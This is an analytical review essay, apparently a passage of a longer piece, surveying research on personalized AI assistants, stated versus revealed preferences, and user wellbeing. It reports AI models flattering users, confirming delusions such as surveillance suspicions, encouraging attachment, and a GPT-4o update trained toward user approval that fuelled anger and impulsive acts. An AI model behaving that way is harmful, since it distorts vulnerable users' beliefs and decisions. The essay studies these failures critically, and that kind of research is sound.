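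They have not tested that explanation directly, and they have little engagement data. They recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only about 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. In a second study, the algorithm's choices again conflicted with Democrats' values but very slightly matched Republicans'. Still, the same problem could arise with a chatbot if its developer measured success by counting messages.

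### What people put in a feed when they design it

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 to design a feed. Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in an ideal feed. They engaged about as much with unreliable and highly partisan sources as with better ones, but gave the better ones significantly more coins.

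The size of this gap means little, because the researchers deliberately left out four people who didn't show one. They also had participants respond quickly when measuring engagement but gave them more time when measuring ideals. The interviews that followed are more useful. Each participant chose one of three invented people, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and arranged posts from a set of 15 into an ideal feed for that person. These feeds resembled a ranking by engagement even less than random orderings did.

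Participants' feeds contained about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement ranking, whereas the re-ranked Twitter feeds had lost many posts from the other side. One reason may be that the young adults were designing for invented people, which Kim and colleagues used so that participants would feel less pressure to make themselves look good. It is easier to choose a balanced feed for a stranger than to read one yourself.

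The two studies also differ in that Twitter users judged one tweet at a time, while the young adults judged a whole feed. A person can sincerely want a balanced feed and still say no to each opposing tweet in it. Similarly, Ruth could prefer a finished draft every Monday and still not want an assistant that always writes her drafts. Ratings of separate answers would miss the second preference, however many she gave.

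Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two had decided to think like a company trying to keep people on its site. The other two sincerely wanted an educational and trustworthy feed, but they didn't know which sources were reliable and ended up choosing attention-grabbing posts that didn't serve that goal.

### Asking a chatbot to decide

Most chatbot users start the exchange themselves, so how they ask is also a choice they may or may not endorse. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined how people ask about personal matters that have no agreed answer. They call a model an oracle when someone asks it to supply the judgement, decision or wording rather than to help them work it out.

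| Task | Treating the model as an oracle | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding someone | Is my colleague annoyed with me? | What else could her message mean? |
| Judging | Was I wrong to complain? | How might each of us see it? |
| Deciding | Should I take the new job? | What should I weigh up? |
| Writing something personal | Write my condolence letter. | Make my letter shorter. |

Ruth's funding appeal falls outside this scheme, which leaves out impersonal business writing, but her condolence letter would count.

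The researchers built a tool that let people donate data from their chat histories without handing over the conversations. Fifty-two Americans who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters uploaded 140,834 messages, some from as early as December 2022. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the messages, and the researchers received only the labels, dates and totals. On a test sample with nine possible labels, Gemini agreed with each of two human annotators a little over 70% of the time.

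Before seeing the results, participants ranked how often they used AI in each way. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most common use. Participants ranked an oracle use near the bottom or left it out in 49% of the cases where it was among their three most common uses, compared with 19% for the other uses. Asking the AI to decide was the group's most common use in the record, but participants' estimates placed it third. Participants may have understood some categories differently from how the software applied them, but 51 of the 52 accepted the analysis as accurate after seeing it.

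Among participants' messages about personal matters, the odds that a given person's request treated the model as an oracle rose by about 40% a year. Convenience seems to explain much of the appeal. 81% of participants said they took personal questions to AI because it was there when they needed it, and 65% said it was faster or easier than asking a person.

The tool then showed people charts of their own use, with examples from their chats. Afterwards, 23 of the 52 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said about the right amount, and 4 said less. When asked to describe one change they would make, 19 said they intended to treat AI as an oracle less often, and 7 wanted to use AI more. One participant felt "a little gross" about how often they had asked what to do. When asking an AI personal questions, 24 wanted an equal balance between direction and help with their own thinking,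 22 leaned towards help with thinking, and 6 leaned towards being told what to do.

Reflection usually requires facts that people don't have, and in this case the missing facts were about their own behaviour. Ruth may not know that she has asked for fifty drafts and never for comments. After seeing the record, she might regret asking for the drafts, or she might decide that she never much wanted to learn to write. Either reaction would be better evidence of her reflective preference than another fifty requests for drafts.

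The reactions in this study are harder to interpret. The charts labelled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", and few people would be proud of a high score on the first. The researchers didn't ask participants how much they wanted to use AI until after showing them the charts, and there was no comparison group, so some participants may have been dissatisfied before they saw the charts. Of the 139 people who qualified, the 52 who completed the study may have been unusually curious about their own habits. Cheng and colleagues did not check whether the 19 who planned to change did so.

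### Picking an answer with a different aim

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether people pick different answers depending on their aim. If someone asks whether to do a PhD, an oracular answer is a recommendation for or against it. A less oracular answer might be a description of what PhD programmes involve, or a question about what draws them to the idea. The researchers used Direct Preference Optimization to train four small open models to give less oracular answers, then compared these with the models' original, oracular ones.

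They recruited 200 people and excluded two who failed a bot check. Each of the remaining 198 saw ten requests, each with one answer from the original model and one from the retrained model. A random half chose the answer they would prefer. The other half chose the answer they would prefer if they wanted to reason about the situation themselves and develop their own interpretation.

| What participants had in mind | Chose the less oracular answer | Compared with an even split |
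|---|---|---|
| Their default preference | 46% | Significantly lower |
| Reasoning for themselves | 53.1% | No significant difference |

The gap between the groups was 7.5 percentage points before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.1 to 12.9. A question like "Which do you prefer?" therefore lets people choose their own aim, which affects the result. A company that trains a model on the answers may be training it to provide whatever people want from a quick comparison.

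But the second group was still almost evenly split, even though the researchers had told them to imagine wanting to think for themselves. Retraining may have made some answers worse in other ways, since the least oracular models scored lowest on an automated measure of quality. Some people may also think better when they have a definite opinion to push against. The participants were judging answers to strangers' dilemmas, and the researchers had given them their aim, so the experiment doesn't show how many of them hold that aim in their own lives. Asking the same people both questions about their own requests would come closer to showing this.

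Models also guess what the user wants. Cheng and colleagues had seven models choose, before answering, whether the user wanted a fast answer, lasting knowledge or help working the problem out. Given the same requests, the three large commercial models chose "fast answer" for 47 to 58% of them, and the four small open models for at most 8%. If an assistant assumes Ruth wants a fast answer, it will write the draft for her.

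### Whether ideals are only aspirations

People don't always live up to the ideals they state, so a sceptic could argue that an assistant should ignore those ideals. Khambatta and colleagues' own results give this argument some support. When the software offered people the article it predicted they would ideally want, 60% preferred to get a random one.

People can also be wrong about what drives their choices. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting AI help with a piece of writing, but urgency had almost no relation to when they chose it. The effort involved predicted their choices best, with a correlation of about 0.6. The ranking error was small, since urgency's average rank was 2.06 and effort's was 2.18. The stronger evidence is that participants mentioned urgency in 66% of the accounts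 they gave afterwards but in only 20% of the reasons they gave at the time. This shows poor insight into past choices, but a person can misjudge why they accepted a draft and still sincerely want to learn.

Some of the apparent gap between what people say they value and what they choose comes from how researchers measure it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 PRISM participants said they valued in an answer with how they rated 29,347 answers. People who gave priority to a quality, such as creativity, favoured answers from models that other participants had perceived as strong in that quality, but not answers whose text scored higher on a computed measure of it. The computed measures had missed this connection between priorities and ratings.

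Specific requests predicted people's ratings better. People who asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more. By that standard, "send me comments instead of a draft" is better evidence of how Ruth will rate an answer than "I want to learn to write". But Chen and colleagues found that no kind of personal information improved predictions of people's choices by more than 0.13 percentage points.

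Kirk and colleagues found that people kept the same ideals over 22 months, but that doesn't settle the matter either, since someone can hold an ideal for years without acting on it. Evidence that people gave something up for an ideal would be more convincing. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 people that included a measure of this kind. Participants made decisions, such as how to invest or share money, some of them after talking to an ordinary chatbot or to one the researchers had made more sycophantic. They rated how useful and enjoyable the chatbot was, and also made a choice, with real consequences, about using the same one for a later decision.

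The more sycophantic chatbot scored lower on both ratings. Demand for using it again was also lower, though the evidence for this was weak ($p < 0.10$). What people said therefore agreed with what they chose. In the *Science* experiments, people had rated sycophantic replies more highly, but the other replies there were critical. The ordinary chatbot in this experiment already flattered its users and gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, so Conlon and Schwardmann conclude only that people did not want even more sycophancy.

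Researchers could test Ruth's ideal in a similar way. On a quiet Sunday, they would let her pay a small amount to have her assistant coach her for the coming week, while leaving her free to switch back to drafts on any evening. If she paid, mostly kept to the coaching and chose it again the following Sunday, it would be hard to call her ideal a mere aspiration. If she switched back every evening, saw the record and dropped the coaching without regret, the sceptic would be right about her. If she switched back every evening but regretted it each time, her choices would still conflict with her ideal, and the researchers would need to find out what happened if she got the coaching anyway.

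Khambatta and colleagues have a little evidence on that, because they made everyone read the recommended article. Among people who would not have chosen it, those who got the ideal recommendation rated themselves 0.27 points more likely, on the seven-point scale, to read similar articles in future than those who got the actual one. If their ideals had been empty talk, the ideal article should have put them off. The researchers had not predicted this result, and the difference between these people and the willing readers only just reached the usual threshold for significance. They also measured only what these readers said they would do, not whether they opened the next such article when they were free to ignore it.

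## Trials that follow users over time

Researchers would have to follow up with Ruth to learn whether she stayed with the coaching and whether it improved her writing. A few teams have followed people through days or weeks of using a chatbot, or contacted them again some weeks after a conversation. Some of these teams randomized whether the chatbot had any information about the person, which separates the effect of personalization from the effect of talking to a chatbot.

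### Noticing personalization

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned 992 people to three groups. The control group's chatbot kept nothing from one day to the next. The memory group's chatbot received a summary of the earlier sessions, and the survey group's received a profile based on the person's intake survey. Each day for five days, participants talked with their chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes about a set topic, such as how they show affection or how to prepare for a difficult conversation.

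The table gives differences from the control group as *d*, the gap between two averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot seemed personalized | +0.67 | +0.79 |
| Closeness to the chatbot, averaged over five days | +0.03 | +0.08 |
| Competence, after the first session | −0.04 | +0.01 |
| Would act on its advice, after the first session | −0.35 | −0.41 |
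| Regret about sharing information | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| Confidence in one's own ability to cope | −0.09 | 0.00 |

Only the first and fourth rows show statistically significant differences. Participants noticed the personalization, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or think it more competent. Every group found the chatbot more useful as the days went by, at about the same rate.

Closeness also grew in every group. Between the first day and the last, it rose by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale in the memory group and about 0.6 points in the control group. A company that watched only the memory group might have credited the memory for the increase.

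A longer trial had a similar result. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They mainly studied chatbots that seek a relationship with the user, for example by joking, claiming feelings or confiding in the user. They made the model warmer or colder by adding a steering vector, which is a set of numbers, to its internal activity at one of five strengths. They also randomized the topic (personal problems or British policy) and whether the model had summaries of the person's earlier conversations.

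People rated whether the AI seemed to remember those conversations on a 100-point scale. The average was 83.6 among those whose model had the summaries and 33.0 among the rest. Memory made no significant difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful people found the AI, but it moved their view of the AI about three points from "tool" towards "friend" and made AI seem slightly more conscious.

People can also feel known by a model that has no record of them. Participants whose models had no memory rated the relationship-seeking ones 13 points more personalized than the others. The pooled model in PRISM-X created a similar impression without any information about the user. A user's report that an assistant "knows me" is therefore weak evidence even that it has used their history.

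### Disclosure and advice

In the five-day trial, people in all three groups described their conversations as equally intimate. A language model counted the personal statements in the transcripts. The memory group averaged 3.34 and the control group 3.04, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.052$). The count also rose faster in the memory group, by about 0.25 a day compared with 0.16. People in the memory group may therefore have told the chatbot more about themselves without noticing.

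They were less willing to take its advice, at least at first. After the first session, agreement that they would act on it was 0.34 points lower in the memory group and 0.39 points lower in the survey group, on a seven-point scale. Both drops were about a quarter of a standard deviation by the usual calculation. Akbulut and colleagues report a larger *d* because they first remove stable differences between people. By the fifth day, the survey group's drop had shrunk by roughly half.

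Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model may put people off if it seems to know them before they have any rapport. That can't explain the memory group's reaction, because on the first day there was no earlier session to remember. But the system prompt for both personalized groups told the model to tailor almost everything it said, vary the personal details it used and match the user's tone. The control group's prompt, printed in the paper's appendix, contains none of these instructions.

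Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts may explain the early drop in advice uptake. The prompts could also have affected every other comparison with the control group, including those that showed no difference. For instance, if the personal details helped but the instructions made the model more irritating, the two effects could have cancelled out. A control model with the same instructions but a swapped profile would have isolated the effect of the personal details.

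One task in the trial tested what people did with bad suggestions. Participants listed uses for a paperclip and could copy ideas from an AI assistant. Half of the assistant's ideas were impossible, such as extending a wifi signal. Neither personalized group copied significantly more of the impossible ideas than the control group. The memory group copied more of the sensible ideas, by about half an idea on average, but this was one of many exploratory results.

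Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, found that personalization made people slightly more likely to follow advice. They gave 2,302 British adults a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o and contacted them again two to three weeks later. Most participants discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. In a random half of the advice conversations, the model had the person's demographic details, questionnaire answers and replies to questions about the problem.

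At the follow-up, 77.7% of people with the personalized model said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% of those with the generic one. In the hobby group the figure was 59.5%. This doesn't necessarily contradict the five-day trial, where participants reported their intentions on the same day. The two trials also used different information. Answers about the problem resemble the foundation's application form more than a record of Ruth's habits, and an adviser can use them to rule out suggestions that won't work.

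Following advice isn't a benefit in itself. Even among people who rated their problem as very severe, 62% said they had done what the chatbot advised. In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot flattered them more were more likely to follow its advice, so a model might raise this figure by flattering users rather than by giving better advice.

### Effects on wellbeing

Luettgau and colleagues measured wellbeing with a single score that combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, mood and life satisfaction. These are the differences in how much that score changed from before the conversation, with 95% intervals.

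| Comparison | Straight after | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Personal advice against hobby chat | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Personalized advice against generic advice | – | +0.05 (0.01 to 0.08) |
| Personalized advice against hobby chat | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |

The last row makes this apparent small success for personalization less impressive, since people who got personalized advice ended up no better off than people who had chatted about hobbies such as gardening or football. Luettgau and colleagues think the personal information probably reduced the harm of dwelling on a problem. But the hobby group was only one of nine conditions, and its interval is wide enough to include a benefit of 0.05.

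People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. That was equally true of advice about hobbies, so perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better. Depression or anxiety became clearly worse for about 6 to 8% of people in every condition.

Kirk and colleagues measured depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact on standard scales before and after the four weeks. Memory had no detectable effect on any of these measures. A warm, relationship-seeking model didn't help either, with an estimated effect on emotional health of 0.00 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.05). People who discussed personal problems ended the trial 0.06 standard deviations worse than those who discussed policy, so the trial could detect quite small differences.

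In the first conversation, people rated the warm, relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the cold, relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm models and came to like the cold ones more. They rated the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

In the longer trial, the advantage in engagement was nearly three times as large on the first day as after four weeks. This decline matters for the blind comparisons in PRISM-X, whose participants judged each model within minutes. Tuning on people's ratings in that study made the models more relationship-seeking.

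On measures of attachment, people with relationship-seeking models were about 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended and about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Over the month, 23% of all participants came to like their model less but became sadder to leave it. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one extra person shows this pattern for every 23 who use a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. Even slight trends count towards this classification, so it is far from a diagnosis of dependence. Still, someone who measured only whether people wanted to come back would have counted these users as satisfied.

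### Friends and other advisers

A chatbot can also affect how people feel about seeking advice from others. After five days of relationship advice from a chatbot, participants in *Tailored to you* were more comfortable taking a personal problem to it than to a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with human advisers fell in the control and memory groups. It held up better in the survey group, where comfort with experts, measured relative to comfort with the chatbot, ended about 0.3 points higher than in the control group ($d = 0.29$).

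Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model with a lot of information about someone behaves so unlike a person that nobody sees it as a substitute for one, but they didn't test this. Their study also had no group without a chatbot, so part of the decline could come from spending a week thinking about difficult relationships.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Participants either had no AI or held four conversations a week with one of three versions of GPT-4o, which affirmed the user's views, stayed neutral or challenged them. Earlier experiments had shown that a single sycophantic conversation can make people less willing to apologize, and here the researchers looked for effects that build up over time. They chose topics on which agreement could do harm, such as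 neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone.

| Sycophantic compared with neutral AI | Difference | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | 0.37 points smaller | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 | 0.20 |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |
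| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

The first two rows are on seven-point scales. People enjoyed their friends' company slightly less, though they didn't withdraw from them. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower enjoyment to participants comparing their friends with the AI. Participants felt better understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral AI but only 0.13 with the sycophantic one. That explanation rests on correlations within the trial, and social satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the result needs replicating. The three chatbots didn't differ in their effect on emotional wellbeing.

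In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. A blind comparison would therefore have favoured the version that left people a little less happy with their social lives over three weeks.

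None of these chatbots kept any memory between conversations, so the trial is evidence about sycophancy, not personalization. The two are connected because profiles made many models more sycophantic in the controlled tests. Ibrahim and colleagues also suspect that a model with a detailed picture of someone could have similar effects without flattery. Akbulut and colleagues' results give that idea little support so far, since their memory group felt no closer to the chatbot than the control group.

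### Exams and exercise

Learning is easier to measure than wellbeing because students can take an exam. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which some students got practice in a personalized order and others in a fixed one. The personalized group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an in-person written exam taken without AI. They had no extra teaching time, and their teachers did no extra work.

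This is better evidence of service than anything from the relationship chatbots, because the researchers judged the software by what students could do afterwards on their own. The software chose what work to set next from students' past behaviour on the platform, as a system that merely fed their habits might. The equivalent test for Ruth would be to write a funding appeal with the assistant switched off.

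The gains seem to have come from students engaging more with the practice. It would have been hard to tell from engagement figures alone whether the tutor was just keeping students busy with easy questions, but the exam results ruled that out.

Other trials with this kind of outcome compare a whole product with an alternative. In *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), students preparing for GCSE science exams, which pupils in England take at about 16, either used an AI tutor called Medly or revised as usual. The tutored group scored 2.56 marks (0.33 standard deviations) higher. Nearly a third of the students never took the final test, including 33.2% of the control group and 27.7% of the tutored group. The true benefit was probably larger than measured if weaker students left, and smaller if stronger students did.

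*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial by Google and the education company Eedi in which 165 students in five British schools learned at least as well from an AI tutor as from human ones. Expert tutors checked every message before the students saw it. But the students may have gained from instant explanations or from more practice, and the trial doesn't show how much adapting to the individual contributed.

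Research on health has the same limitation. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial that compared a wellbeing app, Flourish, with a control condition. In *Bloom* (2025), 54 people used an exercise app for four weeks, with or without a language model as coach. Both comparisons test the product as a whole.

A message in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) mentions that the person is busy with exams, then suggests keeping a log of short walks between study sessions. The mention of exams makes the message feel personal, but a log of short walks would suit almost anybody. To find out whether the personal detail made people walk more, researchers would have to send some people the same suggestion without it and compare the two groups' step counts.

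### What a null result can mean

A finding of no difference depends first on what the researchers measured.

| Trial | Attitudes to the AI | Closest measures of welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Akbulut and colleagues | Closeness, usefulness, competence, regret | Three questions about coping with difficulties |
| Kirk and colleagues | Liking, attachment, tool or friend | Depression and anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness, social contact |
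| Luettgau and colleagues | Whether the advice helped | Depression, anxiety, mood, life satisfaction |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Feeling understood, preference for AI advice | Emotional wellbeing, social satisfaction, time with others |
| *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* | – | Score on an exam taken without AI |

*Tailored to you* measured almost exclusively attitudes and behaviour towards the AI. It did not measure whether personalized advice improved anyone's relationships, so its null results provide very little evidence on that question.

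A trial can also be too small. Suppose personalization truly changes an outcome by $d$ standard deviations, and there are $n$ people in each of two groups. The chance of a statistically significant result in the right direction, which statisticians call power, is roughly

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\left(d\sqrt{n/2} - 1.96\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| True difference | 36 per group | 330 per group | 1,000 per group |
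|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6% | 25% | 61% |
| 0.15 | 9% | 49% | 92% |
| 0.30 | 25% | 97% | Nearly 100% |

The first column uses a study size typical of the 51 learning studies in an earlier meta-analysis, which the paper on the personalized tutor cites. A study of that size would have missed the tutor's gain of 0.15 about nine times in ten.

The middle column is close to *Tailored to you*. Akbulut and colleagues designed their trial to detect differences of at least 0.30 and planned for 380 people in each group, but got about 330. Their figures for closeness imply a 95% interval from about −0.2 to +0.3 points on a seven-point scale for the survey group. This rules out a large effect on closeness but not a small one.

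Kirk and colleagues could be more precise, because about 1,000 people in their trial used an AI with memory and 1,000 used one without. They also measured wellbeing at the start, which let them account for stable differences between people and roughly halved their margin of error. If memory had improved wellbeing by as much as a tenth of a standard deviation, they would probably have detected it.

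Short trials may end before a benefit appears, or measure a reaction that later fades. The survey group's reluctance to take advice had roughly halved in five days. People at first found the warm chatbots more engaging than the cold ones, but that gap shrank by more than half over four weeks. Improving a relationship with a sister, or a funding appeal, could easily take longer than either trial.

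The personalization may also have been too weak to matter, even though people noticed it. Someone who spends 20 minutes describing a quarrel tells the chatbot most of what it needs to know, whether or not it has a profile. Akbulut and colleagues told their models to use only what people had stated and infer nothing further. In the four-week trial, half the participants debated government policy, where a record of someone's life is little help. The paper's statistical model doesn't estimate the effect of memory separately for personal and policy conversations, so a benefit confined to personal conversations would appear at about half its size.

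The remaining possibility is that this kind of memory does nothing for people's wellbeing. The four-week trial supports this fairly well for short daily chats with a model that has summaries of the previous ones, but it is much weaker evidence about an assistant that someone has used for a year. Ruth's remark that she wanted to learn to write should change what her assistant does on Monday, but no participant in these conversation trials had a chatbot with a record that old.

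## What records of real use show

AI companies hold records that old from people who use an assistant for their own purposes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for signs that the assistant might be harming its users. To protect privacy, language models read the conversations and the researchers saw only aggregate statistics and summaries, so they couldn't follow one person from one conversation to the next.

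### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

In Sharma and colleagues' terms, an assistant disempowers someone if it makes their beliefs less accurate, leads them to value judgements that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values. Suppose a coworker hasn't answered Ruth's email, and she asks the assistant why. The assistant would distort her beliefs if it confirmed, without evidence, that he resents her. It would distort her values if it persuaded her to put herself first when she cares more about keeping the peace. It would distort her actions if it wrote a cutting message that didn't reflect how she wants to treat people, and she sent it.

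A transcript rarely shows what someone values or what they did next, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to such a distortion. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild, for example, and confirming a delusion counted as severe. Opus also flagged signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent.

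| What the conversation could distort | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Values | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. The rates were also higher when users seemed vulnerable, emotionally attached to the AI or dependent on it.

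Users' beliefs were most often at risk because Claude agreed with something they already thought. In some conversations, it answered suspicions of surveillance with words like "CONFIRMED". Controlled tests provoke the same mirroring, but these cases occurred in ordinary use. Values are distorted in almost the opposite way, with the model's judgement replacing the user's. When users' actions were at risk, Claude had usually written a complete script for a personal message, usually at the user's request.

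These rates are rough. Opus came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level for everything except severe cases. Small error rates also matter more when the event is rare. A rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 1,140 conversations in this sample, and if Opus had wrongly rated just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about 750 of them. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their results as precise estimates.

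Ruth's fifty drafts would hardly show up in such a study. Opus would assess each evening's request separately, and Claude's help with a low-stakes task doesn't count as distortion. Sharma and colleagues also don't treat losing a skill as disempowering in itself. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS has lost nothing that matters to them. The exception is a skill that people need to act on their values. Ruth's writing might be one, but the evidence that she values it is in a conversation from a year earlier.

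### Ratings at the time and afterwards

To find out whether users liked such conversations, the researchers analysed a second set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than average in all three categories. The share fell below average when there were signs that the user's values or actions had actually become distorted, but stayed above average when there were signs of distorted beliefs.

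Anthropic's summary describes this as a gap between how users see these conversations in the moment and how they see them afterwards. The evidence for such a gap is weaker than it looks, because nobody rated the same conversation twice. Regret was also one of the signs that a distortion had happened, so the worse ratings for conversations with those signs are unsurprising. The result for beliefs is more informative. People who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators, mostly kept believing them and rating the conversations favorably, so their ratings would not reveal that anything had gone wrong.

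The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose over the year. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles. Users may also have had fewer simple failures to complain about as models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger part of the sample.

Ratings can influence later models through a preference model, a program that learns which answers people prefer and then scores new ones during training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and selecting the highest-scoring answers hardly changed the share that were disempowering. Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, so its scores didn't simply reflect users' approval, but they also did little to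 steer Claude away from disempowering answers.

### The update OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' approval a more direct role in training when it updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

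During this stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. OpenAI had added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

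An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6.5.

OpenAI tested the new version before releasing it.

| Check before release | Result |
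|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the release process |

OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". Its A/B tests compare users of the new version with users of the old one, so OpenAI had the comparison group that Sharma and colleagues lacked. But the tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and a flattering assistant can do well on all of these. The only warning in the table came from people whose job was to judge whether the model behaved as it should.

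The account contains no figures on how many people the update harmed. OpenAI based its judgement on the behaviour itself, which it thought could affect mental health, encourage emotional over-reliance and lead to risky decisions. The case still shows that a company can approve a model on the usual measures and consider it unsafe for users a few days later. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

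OpenAI wrote that user memory sometimes made the effects of sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. The controlled tests with profiles have since provided such evidence for other models. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and added that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. That is true, but separate personalities trained on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings wouldn't have solved this problem, because each user would have got the kind of flattery they liked best.

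### What ChatGPT stores about its users

A stored profile shows part of the information an assistant can use. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined saved memories in data donated by 80 ChatGPT users, who had requested it under European data protection law. Of these users, 65 had memories, 2,050 in total.

ChatGPT had saved 96% of these entries without an explicit request. The researchers searched the message before each entry for words such as "remember" or "store" and found a request in only 84 cases. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) rightly cautions that this doesn't mean users had no control over what was saved. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT may save useful details unprompted. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports almost the same figure, 95.4%,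 for 7,051 entries from 766 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

Dash and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the entries. It labelled 28% as containing personal data, as European law defines it, and 52% as describing the user's state of mind. Of the entries describing a state of mind, 73% recorded a desire, 16% an intention, 14% an emotion and 11% a belief. An entry could fall into more than one category.

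GPT-4o also rated how well the person's history supported each entry. It classified 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported.

| What the user asked for | What ChatGPT stored | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to ask at the end of a job interview | The user is preparing for a job interview | Paraphrased |
| Cheap meals that give more energy | The user wants more energy through a better diet | Logically inferred |
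| Bands like Nirvana | The user likes Nirvana | Weakly supported |

Some low ratings were too harsh because the information was in an uploaded file that GPT-4o couldn't see. The high ratings may be too generous because the history included earlier memories. If ChatGPT wrongly recorded that Ruth hates writing, a later entry could count as well supported because it matched the first. The same problem affects the study's most quoted result, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, because it measures overlapping words, and an entry can reuse someone's words but misstate what they meant.

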